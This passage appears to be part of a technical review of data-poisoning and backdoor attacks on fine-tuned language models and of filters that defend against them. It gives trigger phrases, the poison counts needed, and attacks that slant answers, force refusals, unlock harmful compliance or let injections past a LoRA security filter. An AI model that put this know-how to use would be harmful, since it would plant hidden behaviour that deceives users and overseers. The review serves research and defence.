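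| Dataset | Mars sentences | Repeated "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| billsum | 7–39% | 5–11% |
| xsum | 4–6% | 1–2% |
| wikitext | 8–11% | 8–13% |
| aeslc | 9–11% | 9–10% |

Unlike the perplexity filter on Mars sentences, this defence usually does better than random removal. It finds two to four times as many trigger tokens on the completion datasets, and up to about twelve times as many on billsum with Mars sentences. The billsum figure rises from 7% with 1% of the data poisoned to 38% with 5%, then stays level, so the model seems to attend more to the trigger as the share of poisoned examples grows. For the other datasets, it would help to know the scores for the same words in an unpoisoned model, because some words attract attention in any model.

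The team also didn't measure whether deleting 39% of the trigger would stop the attack. The Mars trigger for billsum has over 50 words, so more than 30 would remain on average, and the experiments with scattered pieces suggest that a third of the trigger is sometimes enough. The defence worked better on a classifier in the original work, where the attention version found about 60% of a four-token trigger sentence in film reviews, and deleting three tokens from each review cut attack success to 18%.

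In that test, deleting three tokens from clean reviews also lowered accuracy, by 8 to 9 points with the attention version and about 16 with the gradient version, because the words a model relies on are often the ones that matter to the review's meaning. Deleting the 50 most-attended words from every bill could well make summaries worse too, but the Jiang paper gives no clean ROUGE score after deletion.

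The choice between the gradient and attention versions may have mattered. For rare-word triggers, He and colleagues found 94 to 99% of the trigger tokens with gradients and only 36 to 61% with attention. The results were closer for sentence triggers. Prefix-tuning could make attention even less reliable, because Petrov and colleagues proved that a prefix can redirect attention only to a limited extent. No one seems to have tried the gradient version on a prefix-tuned generator, where the loss could be computed on the first few output tokens instead of a label.

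### Looking for the repeated output

The team didn't try the most obvious check, which is to look for repeated text. With 5% poison, about 950 bills in billsum have the medical passage as their summary, word for word, so sorting the summaries by frequency would put it at the top of the list. In the completion datasets, a search for long repeated strings would also find the poison.

An attacker can make poisoned samples harder to detect by adding a short fixed text to an otherwise correct output, so that no two outputs are identical. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RFTC, a two-stage filter for this case.

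1. A small, separately trained reference model produces its own output for each input. The filter splits the output in the training data into sentences and checks how many of each sentence's word pairs also occur in the reference output. If any sentence has too few, the example is suspicious.
2. The filter represents each suspicious output by its words, giving more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, and groups similar outputs into clusters. It keeps the most spread-out cluster as clean and discards the rest, since outputs that share the attacker's text lie close together.

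Many honest examples fail the first stage because the reference model is weak, and the second stage is there to rescue them.

The tests used two Chinese–English translation datasets and a question-answering dataset, with 1 to 5% of the examples poisoned. The attacker added a rude sentence, such as "Get out of my way!", after a correct translation. The victim fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with QLoRA, which is LoRA on a base model stored at reduced precision. On the full translation datasets, RFTC caught 96 to 99.8% of the poisoned examples with almost no false alarms, and the attack success rate fell from 80–92% to zero. ONION caught all the poisoned examples that had rare-word triggers, but it also flagged 77 to 85% of the clean examples.

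RFTC would very likely catch the Jiang poison, since no reference summariser would mention tumour lysis syndrome in a summary of a bill. It would work poorly against an attacker who wants the model to express a certain attitude in many different wordings, as in the iPhone attack.

### Filtering by gradients

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, which filters training examples by how each would change the model. For each example, it computes the gradient of the loss at the layer that turns the model's internal vectors into token scores, then compresses that gradient to 32 numbers. It sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. The idea is that poisoned examples would all change the model in much the same way.

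With 10% of the data poisoned and LoRA at rank 4, attack success fell to zero on all four question-answering datasets, from between 82 and 99% on Llama-2-7B. Clean accuracy stayed within three points of the undefended model's. On one dataset, the filter took 40 minutes, compared with about four hours for training. The filter always forms two clusters, so it would also discard part of a clean dataset.

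GraCeFul did less well on translation. When Chen and colleagues ran it on samples of 10,000 sentence pairs, it sometimes missed most of the poisoned data. They also report attack success after a filter has removed only part of the poisoned data, which the Jiang paper does not.

| Dataset and trigger | Poison caught | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017, pair of interjections | 34% | 90% | 87% |
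| IWSLT2017, rare word | 49% | 82% | 79% |
| WMT18, rare word | 84% | 85% | 62% |
| IWSLT2017, sentence structure | 98% | 87% | 0% |

Catching half of the poison made almost no difference. If billsum behaves similarly, a perplexity filter that catches 60 to 70% of the "cf" examples would leave the backdoor largely intact. There is no fixed share that a defence must catch, though. On one question-answering dataset, GraCeFul missed 11 to 13% of the poison, around 40 examples, and the attack still failed completely.

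The newer GradSentry scores each gradient separately, without clustering. It measures how evenly the gradient is spread over its 16 strongest directions, from 0 (all in one direction) to 1 (equal in all), and discards examples that score above a cut-off. In the study that also tested ONION, GradSentry caught every poisoned example and reduced attack success to zero in all 16 settings under LoRA, and did the same under full fine-tuning. It also discarded some clean examples. On WebQA, it caught every poisoned example but had an F1 of about 0.71, so over 40% of the examples it discarded were clean.

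Zhao and colleagues explain the higher scores by saying that a poisoned example has to teach both the normal task and the backdoor. There may be a simpler reason. At the output layer, the gradient is a sum with one term per output token:

$$G=\sum_{t}(p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

$p_t$ holds the model's predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the internal vector at that position. Each term adds at most one direction. Wu and colleagues report that clean answers in these four datasets average about five tokens, so a typical score can't exceed $\ln 5/\ln 16\approx0.58$. The poisoned answers add an invitation to click on a link, long enough to raise the limit to nearly 1. GradSentry may therefore be detecting longer answers. In billsum, where clean summaries are long too, this difference would shrink or vanish.

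Another weakness of scoring examples separately is that it ignores how each example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned set can fail to plant a backdoor by itself but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learns from the clean examples that the trigger is what separates the two kinds of output.

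All three filters for generated text have passed tests with LoRA or QLoRA, but none has with prefix-tuning. That gap is probably minor, because the filters work on the data before training, not on the added parameters. Output length is a larger uncertainty for the gradient methods, because their own tests used answers of a few words. All three filters need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished adapter doesn't have.

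## Poisoned LoRA adapters: rank and the number of poisoned examples

In the May preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how little poisoned data is needed to plant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. The adapters turn a general model into a security filter that reads a prompt and answers with one word, INJECTION or BENIGN. An injection is text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions, and the backdoor lets anyone who knows the trigger get an injection past the filter.

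Lelle's adapters output only one word, so the study bears only indirectly on long-form generation. Starting a fixed passage is a little like choosing a label, but the model must also learn the passage, which Lelle's adapters don't have to do. The comparison is weaker for an attack that needs many different wordings, because no single first word determines the rest of the output.

### From 10 to 25 poisoned prompts

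The base model is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has about 25 times as many parameters as T5-small. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters on a public set of 546 labelled prompts. To poison the set, Lelle copied some of the injections, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and changed its label to BENIGN. (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) The original injections stayed in the data with their correct labels, so each poisoned prompt differed from its original only in the trigger and the label. This makes the link between trigger and label unusually clear.

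The test set contains 60 injections. Attack success is the share that the adapter lets through when the trigger comes first. An answer that is neither of the two words also counts as a success. Lelle later repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure from a single training run, and the other figures are averages of three runs.

| Poisoned examples | Poison percentage | Attack success, Qwen 1.5B | Attack success, Qwen 7B |
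|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 0%* | 6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0%* | 26% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 73% | 100%* |
| 24 | 4.2% | 94% | – |
| 25 | 4.4% | 100%* | 100%* |
| 50 | 8.4% | 100%* | 100%* |

On the smaller model, the attack's success rate rose from 2% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. An adapter trained without poison also had a 2% success rate, so 10 examples had no effect. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7% with no poisoned examples and with 25, so a victim who checked only that figure would see nothing wrong.

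The first sweep tested no counts between 10 and 25 examples, which made the change look abrupt. A second sweep, with three runs at every count from 15 to 24, shows a steep, somewhat noisy rise. The average fell from 79% to 69% between 21 and 22 examples. Runs differed most between 18 and 22 examples, and Lelle concludes that some injections are more effective as poison than others. That may be true, but one random seed set the choice of injections, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so any of the three could have caused the spread.

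The preprint gives 25 poisoned examples as 4.2% of the training set, but its own numbers make it 4.4% (25/571). The 4.2% figure is 23/546, where 23 is the number of poisoned examples at which average success first passed 90% and 546 counts only the clean examples. The difference hardly matters in practice, and the number of poisoned examples is more informative than either percentage.

### Rank 8, 16 and 32

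To see whether the attack depends on rank, Lelle trained further adapters on Qwen 1.5B at ranks 8 and 32, with 25 poisoned examples as before.

| Rank | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

The rank-16 figure again comes from the single run in the first sweep. The nearest setting with three runs used 24 examples and averaged 94%. Even against that lower figure, the gap to rank 8 is too large to be noise, because all three rank-8 adapters let through between 31 and 33 of the 60 injections.

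This resembles the effect of adding virtual tokens on billsum, which made the attack much more successful but barely changed clean summaries. In both cases, the clean task needed less capacity than the backdoor. The similarity gives some support for treating rank and prefix length as two versions of the same setting, but each comparison covers only a few models.

A lack of parameters can't be the problem with the rank-8 adapter. Counting only the query and output matrices, 1,536 × 1,536 in each of 28 layers, a rank-8 adapter has almost 1.4 million parameters, and Lelle's adapters also change five other matrices per layer. By comparison, the prefix that stored the whole medical passage for billsum had 307,200 parameters. A weaker multiplier wasn't the problem either, because Lelle changed only the rank, which made the factor $\alpha/r$ in LoRA's formula 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32.

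Training length is a more likely explanation. Lelle trained every adapter for 200 steps of 16 examples, or 5.6 passes through the data, so each poisoned prompt came up five or six times. A rank-8 adapter might need more repetitions to learn the same backdoor, but the preprint didn't vary the number of steps.

A prefix of virtual tokens acts only through attention, while Lelle's LoRA adapters also change the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after the attention step. The backdoor seems to depend on these layers. Lelle took one poisoned adapter and replaced its internal values with those of a clean adapter, for one type of matrix and four neighbouring layers at a time. Replacing the output of the feed-forward step in layers 18 to 21 cut attack success from 73% to 3%, while replacing the attention values never cut it below 47%. The test used only one adapter of each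 kind and 30 injections, so the exact layers may not hold up. The results raise the question of whether adapters that change only attention matrices, which are also common, would be harder to poison. Lelle names this as an experiment still to run.

Choosing a low rank is a weak defence, because an attacker might make up for it with a few more poisoned examples. About 19 poisoned examples at rank 16 gave the same success rate as 25 at rank 8. A 53% success rate also understates the risk to the victim, because the filter always picks its most probable word. A given prompt with the trigger therefore either gets through every time or never does, and an attacker who finds one wording that works can keep using it.

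If the attacker publishes the finished adapter, as Lelle assumes, the user has no say in its rank. But the attack needs only poisoned data and ordinary training, so a data supplier could also carry it out against a victim who happened to choose a high enough rank.

### Fewer examples for a larger model

The 7B model needed much less poison than the 1.5B model. With ten poisoned examples, attack success averaged 85% on the 7B model and 2% on the 1.5B model. The preprint's summary reports 58% attack success on the 7B model with five poisoned examples, but that is the best of three runs. The other two reached 3% and 15%, and the average was 26%. Lelle also places the midpoint of the 7B model's transition below 1% poison, while average attack success passes 50% somewhere between five and seven examples, or 0.9% and 1.3% poison.

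Part of the gain may come from the adapter. At the same rank, an update to a 7B attention matrix has more than twice as many parameters, because the model is 3,584 wide instead of 1,536. Whatever the cause, this is the best evidence so far on whether the thresholds in the Jiang experiments carry over to larger models, a question those experiments left open. With LoRA and a one-word output, the threshold is lower for the larger model.

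On Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different family, 25 poisoned examples gave much less consistent results. Two of the three adapters let through 72 to 97% of the injections, depending on the run and the evaluation. The third let through at most 30%. Clean accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.8%, or about four of the 116 test prompts, a slightly larger drop than on Qwen.

### What the adapter learned to recognise

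An adapter trained on "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" may react to other wording. Lelle tried 42 openings on the poisoned Qwen 1.5B adapters. The average success rates below are for adapters trained with 50 poisoned examples.

| Opening | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 96% |
| RFC references without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 17% |
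| Other technical standards without one | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |

The adapter had learned to respond to "RFC", and the rest of the phrase had little effect. Lelle had expected it to learn the more abstract pattern of an authority followed by a section number, which would have fitted the training data just as well. The training objective doesn't favor reacting to the whole phrase, so an adapter can learn any feature that separates the poisoned prompts from the clean ones. The word "RFC" is sufficient if no clean injection mentions an RFC.

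Other RFC references with a section number triggered the backdoor reliably only at higher numbers of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples, they worked 26% of the time and the exact trigger worked 53% of the time. With 25, the figures were 92% and 100%. Lelle suggests that the adapter first memorises something close to the full string and then comes to rely on the simpler feature as the training signal grows. The results for 20 and 25 examples come from separate adapters, so they can't show whether one adapter goes through both stages.

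Llama 3.2 1B responded to a different part of the same phrase. Its two strongly backdoored adapters let through 89 to 96% of injections whose opening began with the lowercase word "per", whatever came after it. The opening "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, worked 85 to 90% of the time. Llama's tokeniser also gives "perfunctory" the first token "per". "PER" in capitals worked only 5 to 8% of the time, and openings that didn't start with these letters averaged 6 to 10%.

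A trigger that widens this much is easier to set off by accident. Such accidents are hard to notice on this task, because the model would label a harmless prompt starting with "per" BENIGN anyway. In a summariser, the same widening would make the model output the medical passage for innocent articles. Neither Jiang paper tested partial or altered versions of the Mars sentences, so it is unknown whether those models needed the full sentence or would have reacted to "Mars" alone.

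Lelle also tested a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". It is about twice as long as the first, yet it averaged 79% success on Qwen 1.5B with 25 poisoned examples. This time the adapter learned most of the phrase. On one adapter, the exact trigger worked 82% of the time. Changing its last letter or its verb lowered success to 78%, and writing it all in capitals lowered it to 42%. No RFC reference had any effect.

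This result conflicts with the finding from prefix-tuning and classifiers that longer triggers tend to work better. Lelle offers several explanations, including that the phrase has no rare word for the adapter to rely on. The explanation that seems most specific to this case is that "system override" sounds like an injection, so the adapter has to learn to treat the phrase as a sign that the input is safe when it would otherwise treat it as a sign of an attack. The shortfall is also smaller than it appears in the preprint, because the 100% used for comparison comes from one adapter, and the RFC trigger averaged 94% in three runs with 24 examples.

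### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Lelle compared LoRA setups only with each other. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA is more resistant to backdoors but less resistant to untargeted poisoning, such as randomly flipped labels.

Their argument starts from how far one training example affects the model's response to another. For a model $F$ with trainable parameters $\theta$, the neural tangent kernel measures this:

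$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta F(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta F(x')$$

If $K$ is large, a training step on $x'$ also changes the output for $x$ a good deal. In the idealised case of infinitely wide layers, $K$ stays constant during training, so its value at the start describes the whole run. Liang and colleagues compare two networks that differ in one layer, which one network trains fully and the other trains through LoRA. If $h(x)$ is the input to that layer,

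$$K_{\text{LoRA}}(x,x')=K_{\text{full}}(x,x')+h(x)^{\top}\big(A^{\top}A-I\big)\,h(x')$$

The LoRA matrix $A$ passes on at most $r$ of the input's $n$ directions and drops the rest. For example, a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 1,536 inputs drops 1,520 directions at first. With the usual starting values, $A$ passes on the remaining directions at about a third of their strength. The added term can therefore only reduce an example's effect on itself, and it vanishes when the rank is full and the starting values are large enough.

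Liang and colleagues infer that LoRA leaves an attacker fewer directions in which a trigger could stand apart from the rest of the input. By the same reasoning, a higher rank should make backdoors easier to plant, as Lelle later found. But Liang and colleagues conclude that having fewer directions makes a model more vulnerable to flipped labels, because its boundary between the classes is simpler and wrong labels distort a simple boundary more.

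The theorem shows that LoRA's updates are smaller and simpler, including what the model learns from clean examples. On its own, it predicts that LoRA learns everything more slowly at a given learning rate, and users routinely make up for that with a higher rate. The theorem doesn't show that smaller updates lead to fewer backdoors. That is an intuition, which the experiments have to support.

Most of the experiments used BERT-large, a classifier, on six tasks with two possible labels. The attackers added a short string of punctuation, the trigger, to some training texts and set their labels to 1. LoRA had rank 8 and a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. On texts with the trigger, LoRA gave up to 30% more correct labels than full fine-tuning on two of the tasks, and on one task there was no real difference. Raising the rank from 4 towards 512 made LoRA less resistant to the backdoor.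 When training labels were flipped, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the loss was greater at low ranks. The paper's advice to keep the rank as low as the task allows therefore reduces the risk from backdoors but increases the risk from flipped labels.

The paper reports precision and recall on triggered texts for four further attacks. We can use these to calculate how often a text that should get label 0 received label 1 instead.

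| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the instruction | 99% | 95% |
| Writing style as the trigger | 49% | 27% |
| Several triggers together | 32% | 18% |
| Poisoned texts with correct labels | 12% | 11% |

Models trained on clean data make this mistake on roughly 8% of texts, so the last attack barely worked on either. LoRA made a clear difference to the two medium-strength attacks but hardly any to the strongest.

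The test closest to text generation used LLaMA-3.2-3B, trained on pairs of instructions and answers, 2% of them poisoned. The backdoor made the model answer requests it should refuse. Three versions of the attack succeeded 87 to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85 to 89% after LoRA. All six rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 99, so the gaps are six, four and two prompts. Liang and colleagues take these gaps as confirmation of their theory, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

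A steep curve like Lelle's would explain most of this if LoRA just raises the number of poisoned examples that a backdoor needs. LoRA and full fine-tuning would then differ greatly at poison percentages on the steep part of the curve, and hardly at all well past it. The 2024 attack with unchanged labels, which LoRA resisted far better than full fine-tuning did, would be on the steep part, and the LLaMA attacks with 2% poison would be past it. Checking this would require repeating Lelle's sweep with full fine-tuning, at more than one learning rate.

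### Number against percentage

If there is such a curve, Lelle's sweeps can't show whether it depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. The 546 clean prompts never changed, so the two rose together.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tests whether a fine-tuning attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when three Latin-looking words followed the request. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and mixed in different numbers of poisoned ones at random, with five runs per setting. Two hundred poisoned examples would be about 17% of the smallest dataset and 0.2% of the largest. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in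 clean data had little effect. The result was the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, including with a backdoor that switches the language of the answer. The Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced with a similar one.

This is in good part because a victim who makes $E$ passes through $P$ poisoned and $N$ clean examples trains on a poisoned example $E\times P$ times, however large $N$ is. More clean data adds training between the poisoned examples, but harmless examples do little to weaken the model's response to a trigger that they don't contain.

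The arithmetic changes if the victim trains for a fixed number of steps. With $S$ steps of $b$ examples each, the model meets poison

$$S\,b\,\frac{P}{N+P}$$

times, which depends on the percentage. Lelle's training was of this kind. Its 3,200 examples included a poisoned one about 140 times when 25 of the 571 prompts carried the trigger. With ten times as many clean prompts and the same 200 steps, that would fall to about 15, and the backdoor would probably fail. The rule that the number matters therefore holds for victims who train longer on larger datasets. Most do, but users who fine-tune on a tight budget may not.

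The effect of adding clean data may also depend on what the data contain. In the Llama experiments, the researchers matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and got a refusal, so exactly half of the harmful requests were always poisoned. The data that grew a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which have little to do with the backdoor. In billsum, by contrast, every clean example is a bill with an ordinary summary, which trains the model not to write the medical passage after a bill. Adding clean bills might therefore dilute the poison more than adding harmless instructions did, though no one seems to have tested this.

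The cases in which someone counted the poisoned examples show how little either measure says by itself.

| Task and model | What training changed | Poisoned examples | Poison percentage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter, Qwen 7B | LoRA, rank 16 | 10 | 1.8% | 85% |
| Prompt filter, Qwen 1.5B | LoRA, rank 16 | 10 | 1.8% | 2% |
| Prompt filter, Qwen 1.5B | LoRA, rank 16 | 25 | 4.4% | 100% |
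| Prompt filter, Qwen 1.5B | LoRA, rank 8 | 25 | 4.4% | 53% |
| Summaries of bills, T5-small | Prefix | 190 | 1% | 98% |
| Summaries of news, T5-small | Prefix | 570 | 1% | 0% |
| Summaries of news, T5-small | All weights | 570 | 1% | 100% |

Ten poisoned examples almost always worked on one model and never on another, and 570 worked fully or not at all depending on the tuning method. These differences are consistent with the Llama result, which concerns a fixed model, method and attack as the clean data grow. But a number such as 250, which was enough in the pre-training experiments, can't serve as a general threshold. The results of two older attacks that used a surname as the trigger are explained somewhat better by the number of poisoned examples than by their percentage. Both attacks reached about 90% success, although their poison percentages differed tenfold and their counts by less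 than a factor of two. The comparison is imperfect because one attacked summarisation and the other translation.

The number of training steps that include poison may be a better measure than the number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that an attack during continued pre-training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so ten examples in one batch would have less effect than ten in separate batches. In Lelle's runs with 25 poisoned prompts, about half of the 200 steps would have included at least one. A victim who uses larger batches takes fewer steps over the same data, which might accidentally make a small amount of poison less effective.

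## Poisoned instruction data and open-ended answers

Jiang and colleagues poisoned models that each did one job, such as summarising bills, but chatbot users expect one model to do whatever they ask. Developers produce such models through instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with a suitable answer. The tuned model can then follow instructions for tasks that weren't in its training data. A backdoor may generalise in the same way, so that a model that learns from a few poisoned tasks to answer a certain phrase strangely also does so in tasks the attacker never touched.

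### One phrase, many tasks

In 2023, Wan and Wallace tested this on T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, using ordinary fine-tuning rather than PEFT. They first tried to make the models treat "James Bond" as a sign of positive text. They trained on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each and poisoned five of the datasets. A typical poisoned example was a scathing review that mentioned James Bond several times and was labeled "positive".

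To test the models, the researchers inserted the name into hostile texts, including threats and hate speech, from 13 datasets the models had never seen. After training on data that included 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the favourable label to 92.8% of these texts.

The attack also worked, though less reliably, when every poisoned label was correct, so checking the labels would not reveal it. The attackers searched for positive texts that mentioned the phrase often but that another model misclassified as negative. In a simple word-counting classifier, such texts produce the largest gradient on the phrase's weight. One hundred of them raised the error rate to 55.6%.

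The second aim was to make the model fail at every task. Wan and Wallace used a collection with 756 training tasks and 119 held-out ones, and set the output of each poisoned example to the trigger phrase. On held-out tasks, scores fell by 39 points on average when the phrase appeared, compared with about 8 points for an unpoisoned model. The attackers could ruin the output but not control it, because the poisoned models rarely repeated the phrase and mostly wrote a single letter or nothing.

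The effect of this second attack depended heavily on the number of poisoned tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, hardly more than without poison. Spreading the same number over 18 tasks gave drops from 8 to 43.5 points across runs, and spreading it over 36 tasks gave drops between 42.9 and 46 points in all runs. A model that sees the trigger in only two tasks can fit the data by learning that the phrase matters in those two, but this narrow rule helps less as the poisoned tasks become more varied.

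Model size had opposite effects on the two attacks. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one, but the 11-billion-parameter model was less prone to degenerate outputs than the smallest model.

Training for two epochs instead of ten cut the success of the James Bond attack from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. Filtering out the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison and cut success to 35.2%. On translation data, catching half of the poison had made almost no difference. Losing half probably mattered more here because 100 poisoned examples were only just enough for the attack to work.

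### Answers that lean one way

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a whole topic as the trigger. Their backdoored model answers questions about, say, Joe Biden as if the user had also asked for a negative description. The poisoned data never contains that hidden request:

1. ChatGPT writes several hundred varied instructions about the topic.
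2. The attacker adds the hidden request to each one, and another OpenAI model answers it.
3. The attacker deletes the request and pairs the original instruction with the slanted answer.

The attack targeted Alpaca, a Llama model tuned on 52,000 instruction pairs. The attackers replaced 520 of the pairs, or 1%. They tested each topic with 200 new instructions and had ChatGPT score the sentiment of the answers from −5 to +5. They counted scores below zero as negative. The main experiments used full fine-tuning, and others used LoRA. The table gives the percentage of negative answers without and with poisoning.

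| Topic | Full fine-tuning, 7B | LoRA, 7B | LoRA, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0 → 44.5 | 1.5 → 33 | 0.5 → 40.5 |
| OpenAI | 6 → 72 | 3 → 61 | 5.5 → 72.5 |
| Abortion | 10 → 32 | 12.5 → 16 | 15.5 → 28 |

With the 7B model, the attack was weaker under LoRA on all three topics. For abortion, the 3.5-point rise under LoRA is only seven answers out of 200, which could be chance. Liang and colleagues also found that LoRA resists backdoors somewhat better. Larger models lost most of that protection. Yan and colleagues took their LoRA settings from a public script, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of rank.

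A result of 44.5% is probably close to the maximum. When the researchers openly asked the stronger OpenAI model to be negative about Biden, 44% of its answers were negative. Many of the test questions ask for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, so a negative answer would be out of place.

The attack needed very little poisoned data. Under full fine-tuning, 26 poisoned examples (0.05%) made 26% of the answers about Biden negative, and 52 made 40% negative. Making the model insert a fixed, harmless print statement into any Python program it wrote took more, so a fixed target is not always easier to teach than a general attitude. The code attack began to work only at 0.5% poisoned data, and at 1% the line appeared in 39.6% of the test programs. Yan and colleagues suggest that this was harder to teach because the line could go anywhere in a program and had nothing to do with the request.

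The share of negative answers changed little on other topics, rising from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump and from 6.2% to 11.5% for DeepMind. The quality of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale, but a user would need outside knowledge to spot the slant.

If an attacker uses a real topic as the trigger, clean data may also cover that topic and counteract the poison. No clean example contained the trigger in the experiments with the Mars sentences, but Alpaca had seven instructions about Biden. With 0.5% poison, adding as many balanced answers about him as there were poisoned examples cut the share of negative answers from 44.5% to 21.5%, and adding twice as many cut it to 13%. These results qualify the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which came from experiments where the clean data didn't contain the trigger.

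Yan and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every training example and kept only those with high ratings, about 9,200 of the 52,000. This filter worked well against negative answers about Biden, leaving about 14 of the 520. It did no better than chance against flattering ones, evidently because praising a politician doesn't lower an answer's accuracy rating. About 106 flattering answers survived, while deleting the same number of examples at random would have left about 93.

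### Five trigger designs under LoRA

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, compared trigger designs across larger chat models, using LoRA for every data-poisoning attack. The backdoors made the model slant its answers, refuse requests with a stock apology, or comply with harmful requests. For the first two behaviours, the researchers drew 500 training and 200 test instructions from Alpaca. Each cell in the table gives the percentage attack success rate for slanted answers, followed by the rate for refusals.

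| Trigger | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic", at a random position | 65 / 95 | 74 / 92 | 85 / 92 | 92 / 92 |
| "Discussing OpenAI", at the front | 14 / 99 | 82 / 91 | 39 / 93 | 73 / 92 |
| "Current year: 2024", at the front | 5 / 55 | 13 / 93 | 13 / 45 | 9 / 58 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 19 / 90 | 28 / 93 | 15 / 91 | 12 / 96 |
| All three together | 63 / 82 | 89 / 82 | 91 / 90 | 80 / 88 |

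The second trigger comes from Yan's attack, but it is now a fixed phrase that the attacker puts in front of an instruction on any topic. Later work on LoRA backdoors, including *LoRA-Patch* (2026), has kept this version.

Refusals were much easier to plant than slanted answers, probably because refusals, like the medical passage, all begin in much the same way.

"Current year: 2024" seems to have been too weak a signal only for the harder behaviour. Li and colleagues suspect that it did badly because numbers are not distinctive enough, but the same phrase made the 13B model refuse 93% of the time, so that model could clearly detect it.

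The fourth row suggests that the amount of poison matters for slanted answers. On the 13B model, the three triggers average 56% when each is trained into a separate model, but 28% when all three are trained into one model and each appears in about a third of the poisoned examples. For refusals, about a third of the poisoned examples was enough.

The backdoors for harmful requests succeeded 79 to 96% of the time. Their training data contained 400 harmful requests with the trigger, each followed by an answer, and 400 without it, each followed by a refusal. Half of the data was therefore poisoned, far more than a data supplier could add unnoticed. On Mistral, the trigger also couldn't raise compliance much, because the original model already complied with 83% of the requests.

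In the benchmark's tests of defences on Llama 2 7B, a fixed refusal was much easier to remove than compliance with harmful requests. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes, cut refusals from 84% to 0.09%, and fine-tuning on 100 clean examples cut them to 38%. For harmful requests, CleanGen still let 42% through, and the other five methods let through 83 to 86%. The benchmark's main results put the rate for harmful requests without any defence at 84%, so those five methods had practically no effect. The table of defences gives that rate as 96%, but the five figures behind this average are identical to the benchmark's results for a different task, sentiment classification.

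### Poisoning the data a second time

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, defend a model by adding backdoors of their own and then training the model to ignore them. They assume a developer must train on a dataset that someone else may have poisoned.

1. The developer replaces 4% of the training examples with new poisoned ones. These use four rare strings as triggers ("mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt"), each with its own nonsense output, such as "Triangle erase seldom vinegar loudly blue fracture".
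2. Instruction tuning on the whole dataset plants both the attacker's backdoor and the developer's. The hope is that the model stores them in overlapping form, as a general habit of answering strangely when the input looks odd.
3. The developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and makes a copy of each one with each of the four triggers.
4. A second round of training on these examples teaches the model to give the normal answer even when one of the developer's triggers is present.

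If the backdoors overlap, unlearning the known ones also removes the unknown one. The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the usual training loss on a clean instruction $x$ and its answer $y$. The second term, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, rewards the model for preferring the normal answer. Here $x_d$ is the instruction with the developer's trigger, $y_d$ is the nonsense output, $\pi$ is the model's probability, and $\sigma$ maps the ratio into a fixed range. If $\pi$ is the probability of a whole answer, the ratio starts so close to zero that the printed formula gives almost no gradient, so the actual code presumably uses the ratio's logarithm, as similar methods do.

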